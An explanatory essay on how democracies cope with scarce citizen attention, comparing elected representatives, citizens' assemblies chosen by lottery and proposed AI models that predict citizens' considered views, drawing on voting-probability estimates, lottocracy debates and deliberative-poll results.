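# Elections, random selection and AI models of citizens' views as answers to limited citizen attention

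## The shortage of citizen attention and three ways of coping with it

Democracies give every adult citizen a say in public decisions, mostly through elections for representatives and occasionally through direct votes on a question. Using that say well takes work. Judging a pension reform means learning how the present scheme is funded, what the reform would change and who would pay for it, and a national government settles hundreds of such questions a year. Most people do little of this work. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, the philosopher Guerrero cites fifty years of research on voter ignorance and distinguishes several kinds. Voters may not know what their representative has done, understand the issue, or know whether a policy would be good for the country or for themselves.

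Citizen capacity is the time, attention and knowledge that a person can give to public questions. It is small compared with the number of questions, which range from ordinary tax laws to choices that might settle what humanity values for a very long time. There are three main proposals for coping with this shortage. Elections pass the work to a few full-time politicians. Random selection passes it to a sample of ordinary citizens who learn about a question and discuss it. The newest proposal is to have AI models predict what each citizen would think after learning and reflecting.

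### Why someone who cares may still not study

The standard explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) assumes that citizens gather more information only if they expect it to be worth more than what they give up to get it, which is mainly time. Information about an election helps a voter pick the party that would serve that voter best. But unless that one vote decides the election, the same party wins however well informed the voter is.

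Downs argued this in words. In symbols, studying pays if

*p* × *q* × *B* > *h* × *w*

where *p* is the chance that the vote is decisive, *q* the chance that studying turns a mistaken vote into a correct one, *B* the benefit of the better result, *h* the hours of study and *w* the value of an hour.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates *p* for the 2008 US presidential election, using state polls from the week before. The estimate multiplies the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

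Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off under the better candidate, needs 20 hours to work out who that is, values an hour at $20, and has a one in ten chance of correcting a mistake by studying. These numbers are invented, but generous. Studying costs the voter $400. Its expected return is $10,000 × 1/60,000,000 × 1/10, or about one six-hundredth of a cent. Even in New Hampshire, it is a hundredth of a cent. Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to change the result to justify the effort of learning.

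That voter counts only personal gains. Suppose instead that a citizen cares about everybody, and that the better candidate is worth $500 on average to each of roughly 340 million Americans, or $170 billion in all. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected return on studying is about $283 for the average voter, which is still less than the cost, and $1,700 for a voter in New Hampshire, which is well above it. Concern for others can therefore overturn Downs's conclusion, but only where the contest is close and the outcome matters a great deal.

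The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that *p* cannot be practically zero in a contested election decided by a single count, though some writers put it there. Suppose there are *n* other voters and the underdog has a probability *u* of winning. The underdog wins in about *n*/2 of the possible tallies, so those tallies have an average probability of 2*u*/*n*. If the distribution of likely results has a single peak, it must fall away from the midpoint on at least one side, and a tie is then at least as likely as the average result on that side. The underdog's side has the lower average, so the probability of a tie is at least about 2*u*/*n* in either case. With a million other voters and an underdog with a 20 percent chance of winning, the chance of being decisive is at least about 1 in 2.5 million.

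Ord explained why this matters in a message to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who quoted it in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). The total benefit grows with the number of people, while the chance of being decisive shrinks only in proportion to it, so the two roughly cancel. Voting is then worthwhile for someone who counts everyone's welfare if the better candidate's benefit to the average citizen exceeds the burden of voting on the voter. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* is stricter, requiring the average benefit to be at least twice that burden and setting a minimum chance of being decisive. These are good arguments for voting, which may take an hour, but they apply less easily to studying, which takes many hours and helps only when it corrects a mistake.

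Downs also reasoned that if most voters were well informed, governments would have to follow policies that served the majority, and everyone in it would benefit, including people who had learned nothing about politics. Each person therefore does best to leave the studying to others. Governments usually solve such collective problems by compulsion, as when they tax people to pay for defense. Downs thought compulsion would fail here, because it is hard to measure how well informed a person is or to agree on how much each person ought to know, and the intrusion would probably do more harm than good.

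He allowed four exceptions: people who enjoy being informed, those who expect a very close election, those who want to sway other voters, and lobbyists. The group that follows politics purely for pleasure seems to be small. *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 US adults, found that only 9 percent follow the news just because they enjoy it. Eight in ten said voters have a responsibility to be informed, and 52 percent said the amount of news wears them out. Despite this sense of duty, the share of adults who follow the news all or most of the time fell from 51 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2025, according to *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to* (Forman-Katz, 2025).

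### Too little time, or too little reason to use it

Voters who have no free time and voters who have no reason to spend it on politics end up equally uninformed, but the same remedy will not work for both. Paid leave might help a nurse with two small children, though it would do little for someone who would spend the day on something else.

The average person in the United States has hours to spare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) puts leisure at 5.2 hours a day in 2025, half of it spent watching television, so the 20 hours of study in the example above would take about as long as the average person spends watching television in eight days. Employed adults with a child under six have only 3.2 hours of leisure a day. For most people, a lack of incentive therefore seems to limit attention more than a lack of time, though time is a serious limit for some.

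Prior and Lupia, in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, tested the effects of money and time separately. Just before the 2004 presidential election, they asked 1,220 Americans 14 factual questions in an online survey, most of them on campaign issues. A randomly chosen half had one minute for each question, and the other half had 24 hours for all 14. Within each half, some people earned a dollar for every correct answer.

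| Condition | Average correct answers out of 14 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute, no pay | 4.5 | |
| One minute, $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | +11% |
| 24 hours, no pay | 5.4 | +18% |
| 24 hours, $1 per correct answer | 5.6 | +24% |

Time and money each helped people answer more questions correctly, and neither made the other significantly more or less effective. People who hardly follow politics gained nothing from money alone, but answered about 31 percent more questions correctly when they had both money and a day to look things up. People with a moderate interest in politics gained a lot from money alone. Even the best-placed group answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Finding out the unemployment rate is also far easier than judging an employment policy.

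### What each response does with the shortage

Elections let citizens delegate the work to specialists. Downs saw representatives as a product of the division of labor, people whose job is to discover and analyze what the public wants. According to Guerrero, the job in principle gives them time to research, access to experts, a staff, and a view of the whole budget. Citizens then have to judge only a few candidates every few years instead of every law. This takes much less attention, but it is subject to the same calculation as before, and voters who have no idea what a representative did cannot sensibly reward or punish the representative for it.

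Sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lottery, gives a few citizens the time to study a question and a reason to do so. It usually takes the form of a citizens' assembly, whose members learn about a question, discuss it, and make recommendations or decisions. By Ord's bound, a member who votes with 100 others on an evenly balanced question has at least about a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the assembly's vote, against 1 in 60 million for the average voter in 2008. At those odds, study is worth the effort, provided that somebody acts on the result. Citizens who are not selected stay about as uninformed as before.

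AI could spare citizens the work of studying an issue by predicting what they would have concluded. AI extrapolation uses data about a person to predict their idealized view, which is the view they would hold under specified better conditions, such as having more knowledge or more time to think. An AI representative is a simpler, related idea, a model of one person that states opinions or votes in that person's name. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes one for every citizen, which would read each bill and vote according to the citizen's preferences unless the citizen stepped in. A model that only copies a citizen's present opinions saves them the trouble of voting but also copies their ignorance. Extrapolation is meant to supply the missing knowledge. However, a citizen who has not studied a bill is badly placed to notice when the prediction is wrong, so some of the shortage returns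 because checking predictions also takes attention.

### Five tests

Several things can go wrong when some people or machines do the thinking for others, and a method that avoids one failure may make another more likely. Five tests cover most of these failures.

- Representativeness is how closely the views that enter a decision match those of the whole population. An assembly on rent control made up mostly of homeowners, in a city of tenants, would probably do badly.
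- Accountability means that an identifiable decision-maker must explain a decision and that somebody can impose consequences for it. A minister who closes a hospital has to defend the closure in parliament and may lose a seat over it.
- Contestability means that people affected can challenge a decision, or a claim about their own views, and get it changed. A man whose AI representative backed a new road could show that he opposes it and have the vote corrected.
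- Cost covers both public money and participants' time. An assembly that meets for six weekends takes twelve days from every member, on top of the bill for staff and rooms.
- Resistance to designer capture is resistance to steering by whoever sets the question, the information, the selection rule or the model. An official who wants an airport can ask an assembly where to build it and never ask whether to.

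Guerrero calls accountability "meaningful" only when the people who can impose consequences also have good information about what the decision-maker did. Without meaningful accountability, he expects officials to serve the powerful. He also calls this capture, but it happens to officials after they are elected, whereas designer capture happens while a process is being set up.

### Delegates and trustees

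Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who follow the instructions of the people they act for, and trustees, who use their own judgment about what is best. The classic defense of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament. Burke was answering a colleague who favored binding instructions from constituents. He granted that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but argued that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and that instructions fix the decision before anyone has heard the debate. Defenders of the delegate reply that a trustee who is free to overrule the voters is also free to ignore them.

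This old dispute matters more when citizens have limited attention. If people have not studied a question, a faithful delegate passes on whatever they happen to think. Members of a citizens' assembly are more like trustees because they vote as they judge best, though they were not chosen for their judgment.

An AI representative can act as a delegate or a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles by having language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how a yes and a no would affect the person in the near and distant future, and chose the vote with the higher weighted total. When the weights favored the long term, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, in line with expert opinion.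 Support for more immigration, on which there is no expert consensus, rose from 59 to 92 percent, toward the position the models took when they were not voting for anyone.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones, but both may come from a single effect. The models' own position already agreed with the experts on every question with an expert consensus, so votes that drifted toward the model's opinion would look both better informed and more biased. Because the voters were invented, the experiment also cannot show what any real person would have concluded after study. AI extrapolation, which aims to work that out, doesn't fit neatly into either of the two roles, because it exercises judgment like a trustee but presents the result as the citizen's own view.

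### Decisions that are easy or hard to undo

A bad tax law does damage until a later parliament repeals it, but a choice about humanity's long-run values, such as which goals to build into very powerful AI systems, may leave nobody able to reverse it. Many decisions, such as signing a treaty, amending a constitution or building a dam, fall between these two in how hard they are to reverse.

The difference matters when attention is short because voters who can repeal a law have less need to study it beforehand. In Downs's account, voters judge a government mainly by how they fared under it in the period just ended, which lets them rely on facts instead of conjecture. They need not understand a tax law in advance if they can see what it did to them and vote accordingly. This method fails for an irreversible choice because the evidence arrives too late to use. Voters also have little more private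 reason than usual to study such a choice beforehand, since most of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

The tests also carry different weight when a decision is irreversible. Voting a government out is a much weaker sanction if its successor cannot undo the policy, so people must be able to challenge and correct such decisions before they take effect. Lavi is enthusiastic about handing legislation to citizens' AI agents, but argues that such a system would need separate mechanisms for different levels of decision, modeled on constitutions, which are deliberately hard to change.

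## The case for elected representatives

Defenders of elections argue that choosing among a handful of parties every few years is enough to produce decent laws, even though most citizens never read a bill.

In an interview by Landemore (2008), *Is representative democracy really democratic?*, the political theorist Bernard Manin restated four arrangements that he says have lasted since the first modern representative governments. Voters elect officials at regular intervals. Between elections, officials have some freedom to depart from what voters want. Citizens may voice opinions and press demands at any time. Public decisions go through "trial by discussion", meaning that debate tests decisions but does not make them.

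Manin stresses that elections recur, which gives officials who will face the voters again a reason to anticipate their verdict. He calls the system mixed because ordinary citizens can dismiss their rulers, but those rulers are always an elite of some kind, since candidates must stand out in a way that voters like in order to win. He does not argue that this is desirable. It puts elections at a disadvantage on representativeness, so their defenders have to find advantages elsewhere.

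### How voters get by with little knowledge

A political party combines its positions on thousands of questions into one program, and over the years its name comes to stand for that program. Its members then specialize in different subjects. *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick 2022) gives the examples of Ted Kennedy on health care and John McCain on defense spending in the US Senate. Both knew enough to question the technical experts, and colleagues who broadly shared their values often deferred to them. A voter who picks a party benefits from both its program and its members' specialized knowledge.

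Voters can also judge by results, as Downs expected them to. Landa and Pevnick (2019) point out in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that it is easier to notice that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. They add that voters who notice only results may sometimes do better than voters who follow what politicians do but have mistaken ideas about which policies work. The second group rewards politicians for pandering to those ideas. However, judging by results works only if the results appear before the next election, and a government that neglects flood defenses may be long out of office when a flood comes.

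Opponents and journalists watch the government between elections. An opposition party gains votes by exposing a failure and a newspaper gains readers, so both have a reason to do the investigating that Downs showed is not worth an ordinary voter's time. Landa and Pevnick think the threat of exposure can improve officials' conduct even when voters rarely pay attention. But rivals also have a reason to exaggerate, and little reason to expose arrangements that suit every sitting politician, such as tight limits on campaign spending. These limits can protect incumbents because challengers usually need to spend more to become known.

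Finally, voters can use cues. A cue is an easily obtained piece of information, such as a party label or an endorsement, that lets a voter guess what they would have concluded after studying. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) when it is reasonable to rely on what somebody else says. The listener has to believe that the speaker knows the subject and either wants the same thing as the listener or has another reason to be honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that somebody will check.

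Lupia had already found voters relying on cues in California, where the 1988 ballot included five complicated, competing measures to reform car insurance. In his exit poll in Los Angeles, voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. Knowing the industry's position helped even those who wanted the opposite.

Cues work less well when voters can't tell who is behind a message, and rich groups can pay for many messages. Landa and Pevnick accept that in any democracy with large differences in wealth, rich groups have more influence than others over poorly informed voters. Guerrero's argument against elections also starts from voters' ignorance.

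### Picking allies or punishing failure

Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, distinguishes two ways for voters to get what they want from politicians. In the sanctions model, the politician's interests conflict with the voters', so voters must monitor the politician and threaten removal. In the selection model, voters look for someone who already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. They can then mostly leave the representative alone.

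Selection saves voters much attention because they make most of the effort once, before the election. Mansbridge thinks it works best when representatives are hard to monitor and face decisions nobody can predict, which describes much of what legislators do. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati, interviewed alongside Manin, says of her own vote, "I choose someone close to my own views". Parties help too, since a party's record usually goes back further than a candidate's.

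The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1999 that the two models don't combine easily. On election day, voters can't change what the incumbent has done, only decide who governs next. If the candidates differ at all in quality, a sensible voter picks the one who looks better for the coming term, so a threat to throw out an incumbent purely as punishment is not credible. Fearon also noted that many Americans favor term limits and distrust politicians who seem too eager to win. Both attitudes would be strange if people thought politicians behave well mainly because they fear losing office.

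Fear of losing office probably still influences how politicians behave. A poor record is evidence of a poor politician, so an incumbent who wants another term has a reason to look competent and honest. But voters can reward only what they see, so a politician may neglect the rest.

### Whether elections produce competent lawmakers

Landa and Pevnick argue that well-designed elections produce a defensible form of epistocracy, or rule by those with special competence. People usually object to epistocracy because citizens will never agree on who is competent, and because any competent group, such as the highly educated, may share biases of class or race. Landa and Pevnick think elections can avoid both problems, and they describe two mechanisms.

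The first argument is that holding office changes people's incentives. Like a member of a citizens' assembly, a legislator has a vote with a real chance of being decisive, so studying a bill is worth the effort. Legislators also want to keep their jobs, which gives them a reason to use what they learn for voters' benefit. These incentives would work even if everyone started out equally able, so the argument doesn't depend on agreeing who the most competent citizens are.

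Each incentive needs the other. A dictator makes decisive choices but answers to nobody. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020), Landa and Pevnick argue that a legislature chosen by lottery would have a milder version of this problem. If a trade association were known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators, both elected members and members chosen by lottery would be tempted to favor it, but only the elected members would risk losing the next election by doing so. Shorter terms would give members chosen by lottery less influence to sell, but would make them more dependent on permanent civil servants. Landa and Pevnick admit that their argument is mostly theoretical, since there is no lottery-based government to study. The argument also applies to elected politicians who are about to retire.

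The second mechanism is selection, in which voters keep good officeholders and replace bad ones. Suppose, as a simple model, that half of all candidates are good, the first officeholder is a random candidate, and voters judge the incumbent correctly 60 percent of the time, replacing those they think are bad with another random candidate. The chance of having a good officeholder is then 50 percent at the start, 55 percent after one election and 57.5 percent after two, and it approaches 60 percent. In this model, the long-run share of good officeholders equals the voters' accuracy, so voters who are right only 40 percent of the time eventually do worse than a lottery among the same candidates.

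The case for choosing representatives by vote depends on voters doing better than chance, and campaign money or a biased press could make them do worse. Landa and Pevnick worry that elections in large countries favor "the preternaturally ambitious, hubristic, shameless and power-hungry", and say that many existing democracies have failed to adopt the institutions their argument needs. They also accept that a majority may overlook a politician's bias against a minority. Their argument therefore supports reforming elections more than accepting them as they are.

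In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg defends democracy without relying on voters' judgment. He finds the critics of voter competence more convincing than its defenders, but argues that competitive elections with universal suffrage make it harder for an elite to entrench itself. Elections can do this even when voters are badly informed, as long as voters sometimes vote a government out and it leaves.

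### Equal chances and equal power

Lottocracy, a system in which legislators are chosen by lottery instead of election, has egalitarian appeal because everyone has the same chance of selection. *The Lottocratic Mentality* (Lafont and Urbinati, 2025) argues that this is the wrong kind of equality. On this view, voters who choose among competing programs exercise power together, and their choice limits what the winners can do until the next election. A lottery equalizes only the chance to "exercise unilateral power over others". A Boston Review review of Guerrero's book *Lottocracy* estimates that, at any given time, about 99.997 percent of citizens under his scheme would have no direct influence on policy.

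Lottocrats can reply that the assembly resembles the public, so it decides as the public would have after study. Lafont and Urbinati answer that this treats the people as if they had a single will. Citizens outside the assembly have their own interests and values and are owed reasons they could accept, but an assembly that claims to be the people in miniature may see no need to give such reasons. Lafont and Urbinati also reject the idea that politics is mainly about solving problems, because people often disagree about what the problems are.

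This seems right about what citizens lose when elections disappear. It is less clear how much power they have now, since one vote almost never decides a national election. Lafont and Urbinati describe a power that voters hold collectively, which no single voter can feel. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, his review of their book, Pénigaud de Mourgues objects that they describe voting in terms of how the institution is supposed to work, not how voters experience it. He adds that rising social inequality since the 1990s has made political influence more unequal. He doesn't conclude that lotteries would do better, since nobody knows how a randomly chosen assembly would behave if it held real power.

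### Bundles and bargains

Voting for a whole package of policies spares voters much study, but it also forces them to accept policies they reject. Landa and Pevnick concede that a single vote is "often too coarse a tool" to make representatives do what even a majority of their constituents favor. A puzzle named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties, shows that the problem can be worse. In the puzzle, five voters choose between two parties on three issues that matter equally to all of them, and each voter backs the party they agree with on most issues.

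| Voter | Fuel tax | Railway | School hours | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Blue | Blue | Green | Blue |
| 2 | Blue | Green | Blue | Blue |
| 3 | Green | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 4 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 5 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Majority | Green | Green | Green | Blue |

Blue wins the election even though most voters agree with Green on every issue. An experiment in Brazil found that real voters disagree with their candidates on particular proposals, but elections in which the winner holds the minority view on every issue are probably rare.

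With more parties, voters could choose one closer to their views, but the parties would then have to bundle their programs after the election to form a coalition. Voting on each issue separately would remove the bundles, but Landa and Pevnick give three reasons against it. All policies draw on one budget, so a body that knows only about health care can't judge whether a hospital is worth more than a school. Policies also affect each other, as transport and the environment do. And every good policy hurts somebody, so somebody has to check that the same people don't lose every time.

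They also doubt that citizens could choose the goals and leave the methods to officials. Suppose voters tell the legislature to minimize the loss of innocent life, and it bans both handguns and abortion. Many people would think the legislature had treated a basic right as a mere method.

Bundling also makes compromise possible. Suppose that a country consists of farmers, commuters and pensioners in equal numbers. An irrigation scheme is worth 6 to each farmer and costs everyone else 2, and a railway is worth 6 to each commuter and costs everyone else 2. In separate votes, each project loses two to one, even though its benefits exceed its costs. A party that promises both projects wins, because farmers and commuters each gain 4. Pensioners lose 4 each, but the country is better off overall. If each project were worth only 3 to the people it helps, both would be wasteful, but the package would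 still win because farmers and commuters would each gain 1.

A bundle can therefore be a fair compromise or a way for two groups to exploit a third. Which one it is depends largely on whether the pensioners can expect to be part of the next bargain. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that losers in a democracy accept defeat because of similar expectations: the contest will go on, and they have some prospect of winning later. This requires lasting groups, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements, whose leaders will have to deal with each other again. People also work out what they want inside these groups, so views collected from separate individuals don't show how negotiation could change those views.

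Their best example is ISAIAH, an organizing group in Minnesota that brings together Muslim centers, churches, rural residents and child-care providers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had spent years meeting regularly to negotiate their differences, and the coalition stayed together. The following year, it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

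A temporary panel has no such history, and its members have probably gone home before the public can complain. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell borrows the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's idea that a body chosen for its resemblance to the public gives information about it, much as a map does about a country. But nobody has authorized the panel to act for them. Similarly, adding up individual views, whether from a survey or from AI models of citizens, might reveal a deal that most people would accept, but there would be nobody to make the deal or keep it.

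Farrell and Han admit that groups like ISAIAH are unusual. They think many American political organizations have become hollow and most people experience politics as a spectacle. Strong groups can also harm democracy, as civic associations in Weimar Germany did when they helped the Nazis rise. Bargaining among lasting groups also tends to neglect people who belong to none of them, including everyone not yet born.

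## The case for randomly selected citizens

A lottery can pick people who belong to no party, union or movement. Its defenders also think that the people it picks, unlike ordinary voters, have a good reason to study the issues.

### Why a member would study

In 2019, after protests against a fuel tax, French president Emmanuel Macron announced a 150-member citizens' assembly on climate change. The political theorist Landemore followed the assembly as a researcher and describes its work in *What if Representative Democracy Isn’t the Only Way?* The members met for seven two-day weekends over nine months, worked online and at home in between, and approved 149 proposals, including compulsory home renovation and vegetarian school meals.

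The size of the group helps explain this effort. Suppose a proposed law would be worth an average of $10 to each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 billion in all, and an evenly divided body of 150 people decides on it. By Ord's bound, each member has at least about a 1 in 150 chance of settling the vote. As in the earlier example, 20 hours of study cost a person $400 and have a one in ten chance of correcting a mistake. One member's studying is then worth about $2.3 million to the country. If the whole country voted instead, and a voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, the same 20 hours would be worth less than $6.

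The member personally gains less than a cent, so a seat doesn't make studying worthwhile for a completely selfish person. It does for anyone who values a stranger's dollar even a thousandth as much as their own, which is probably most people. Pay and a fixed timetable make up for the lack of time, but they don't reward learning, because a member who ignores the briefings earns as much as one who takes notes.

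Before the draw, a lottery gives nobody more influence than a vote would. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so each has a 150 in 270 million chance of a seat in a 150-member assembly, and then a 1 in 150 chance of deciding its vote. The combined chance is 1 in 270 million, about the same as in an evenly divided vote of all adults. The lottery concentrates influence in a few people instead of spreading it too thinly to be worth using.

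Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, give another reason why members of a small group may study an issue, even if nobody in government will act on what they conclude. Members must explain themselves to each other, and psychological research suggests that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments.

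### Guerrero's dilemma for elections

Guerrero argues that elections produce bad policy whether or not officials follow public opinion. If officials follow it closely, ignorant opinions become law. If they use their own judgment, voters who don't know what the officials are doing can't reward or punish them for it.

Interest groups can then influence policy. A chemical company, for example, may employ people to read every draft of a drinking water rule that hardly any voters have heard of. The officials who write the rule know that the company is paying closer attention than the public. Guerrero thinks this is the more likely failure. He cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that US policy mostly follows the preferences of the richest Americans when they disagree with the middle and working classes.

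The dilemma is weaker if there is a middle course. Landa and Pevnick describe one in which officials ignore voters' opinions on details but fear how voters will judge the results. Voters get much of their information from parties and journalists, so Guerrero's argument depends on how badly these sources inform them. He thinks the problem would persist even where voters choose among several parties' lists, because those voters also lack the time to understand policy.

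Rutgers Today's *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature* argues that officials care most about what they can take credit for before the next election, so they neglect slow problems such as climate change. Members chosen by lottery don't have to worry about the next election. That could be an advantage in choices that affect many generations, though a lottery gives members no special reason to care about people born a century later.

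### Twenty legislatures

Guerrero proposes choosing lawmakers by lottery and giving each of them only one subject. Lawmakers would have more time to learn their subject, and a dispute about abortion couldn't hold up a bill on water pipes. This division is easier with a lottery than with elections, which would require voters to choose a representative for every subject when they already know little about the candidates for minor offices.

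The 2024 book *Lottocracy* proposes 20 national legislatures, each with 450 members and its own subject, such as education or water quality. Members serve for three years, and 150 members of each body are replaced every year. This brings in 3,000 new members a year across all the bodies, while two-thirds of each body has at least a year's experience.

Boston Review describes how such a body would make a law. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups propose policies, and the 300 experienced members choose which ones to consider. Members of the public who can spare a week may follow day-long discussions of the final five proposals and take part in a poll that guides the members. The legislature then hears from experts, perhaps drawn at random from a database, and from advocates who have gathered enough signatures or endorsements. A separate assembly of veteran members oversees this stage. The members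 then debate and vote.

People could refuse a seat. To persuade them to serve, Guerrero suggests a salary of at least $100,000, or 110 percent of their usual income if they earn more than that. Some would still refuse, so the members might not match the public.

Greene's review *Lottocracy* (2026) reports his estimate that a citizen would have about a 12 percent chance of serving at some point in life, which he considers more meaningful than a tiny chance of swinging an election. The national legislatures can account for very little of that figure, because about four million Americans turn 18 each year and 3,000 new seats a year would reach roughly one person in 1,300. Nearly all the places would have to be on other bodies, presumably state and local ones. The political theorist Élise Rouméas, quoted in Leiden University's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), similarly says that whether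 a lottery ticket is more democratic than a vote may depend on how likely the ticket is to be drawn.

### Landemore's open democracy

Landemore called her version "open democracy" in earlier work and "politics without politicians" in her 2026 book of that name. She says she resisted the idea for a decade or more, hoping that reforms such as limits on campaign money would be enough. She now imagines several hundred people, chosen by national lottery, meeting in something like a parliament to work on a problem such as housing or opioid addiction. Others would replace them after a few months. Similar bodies would work at the local level.

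Guerrero's members would spend three years on one subject, which makes them closer to professional legislators on fixed terms, while Landemore's would serve for a few months, more like jurors. The longer term should produce more expertise, but a few months away from home are easier to accept. Landemore also keeps more of the existing system. Her assemblies might advise a legislature, send proposals to a referendum, or make law themselves, and she wants citizens to keep voting on issues even if they stop voting for politicians.

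Landemore's main complaint is that elections favor bold, wealthy and well-connected people over those she calls "the shy". In *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?*, she proposes "one person, one lottery ticket" instead. In a lecture reported by Leiden University, she added that rotation makes politics less attractive as a career and gives lobbyists fewer future jobs to offer. She also said that people with varied backgrounds solve problems better together.

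The claim about problem-solving draws on research into collective intelligence. Porter's *Policy by the People* gives the field's most famous example, a county fair where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Many were wrong, but the median guess was nearly exact. The median can be this accurate when people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. Members of an assembly read the same briefing and hear the same experts, so they may make the same mistakes. Some of the questions they face also have no correct answer to estimate, since people who agree on every fact about assisted dying can still disagree about whether to allow it.

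Porter likes much of the book but doubts that a lottery can get rid of political leaders. Landemore describes a surgeon in the French climate assembly, whom she calls Omar. He shouted at experts and seemed unpleasant to her, and she was puzzled that the other members liked and respected him. Porter sees Omar as a budding leader and expects that in a system run by lottery, shy and tired people would gradually defer to people like him, and might eventually want to vote for them.

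In *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, Shoemaker (2024) gives a reason to prefer lotteries even if they don't produce better policy. In 2017, Tom Reed, a member of Congress who wanted to repeal a health insurance law, faced angry voters at a public meeting. Reed said he was acting for the whole district. When somebody pointed to a poll in which only 17 percent of the district agreed with him, he replied that repeal was good for them anyway. Shoemaker blames the job itself, because one person who stands in for the public outranks every other citizen. In an assembly chosen by lottery, only the whole group stands in for the public, and each member soon returns to ordinary life. But an assembly could answer protesters much as Reed did.

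### Advice and decisions

According to Landemore, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has recorded close to 800 bodies of citizens chosen by lottery to advise governments. In Ireland, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended looser abortion laws, and the government then decided to hold a referendum, in which voters approved the change.

Macron had promised to put the French climate proposals into effect directly, hold a referendum on them or submit them to parliament. Porter writes that almost all of them became law, but The Connexion's *Power to the (shy) people* reports that France adopted only some, often in modified form, such as the ban on short flights where a train can replace them. That account fits better with Porter's own report that the members ended up very dissatisfied because they thought politicians had taken control away from them.

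Porter would like to see at least one clearly successful assembly that had the final say on a pressing national issue before anyone replaces a legislature. Advisory assemblies have shown that ordinary people will do the work. At a later French assembly on end-of-life care, 184 of 185 members stayed until the end, although people who accept such an invitation are probably keener than average. Advisory assemblies provide much less evidence about how members of a binding assembly would cope with lobbying, because a company has little reason to court people whose advice the government can ignore. Guerrero himself recommends starting with small experiments.

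### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. It produces no group decision, so it is a weaker test of government by lottery than an assembly, but it better measures whether people change their minds. One of the best-known polls, America in One Room, took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019.

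1. A polling organization recruits a random sample. In this case it was NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, which recruited 526 registered voters, of whom 523 finished.
2. Participants answer a survey before they see any material. Here, they rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
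3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views check it for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups. The Dallas groups had about 13 people, assigned at random, and moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree with each other answers them in front of everyone.
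6. Participants answer the survey again in private. They never vote by show of hands, which reduces the pressure to conform.
7. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions. This group had 844 people.

The second survey measures considered opinions, the views people hold after receiving information and discussing it. The table shows some of the largest changes reported in the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* summary.

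| Proposal | Support among all participants | Party that moved most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 45% to 25% | Republicans, 79% to 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% to 74% | Republicans, 23% to 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law | 35% to 25% | Republicans, 68% to 48% |
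| Enroll everyone in Medicare, the public health insurance program | 48% to 40% | Democrats, 70% to 56% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% to 39% | Democrats, down 23 points |

Opinions in the control group hardly changed. Participants' scores on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 percent, while the control group's rose by one percentage point. Participants therefore learned something over the weekend, but they still got 40 percent of the questions wrong.

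### How far to trust the changes

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. The gap between the parties' average ratings narrowed on all five immigration proposals in that group, but it narrowed significantly on only three of the six environmental ones. The typical change is also smaller than the table suggests. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) found in *DeliberationBench* that the gap shrank by an average of 0.31 points on the same scale across proposals from four US deliberative polls.

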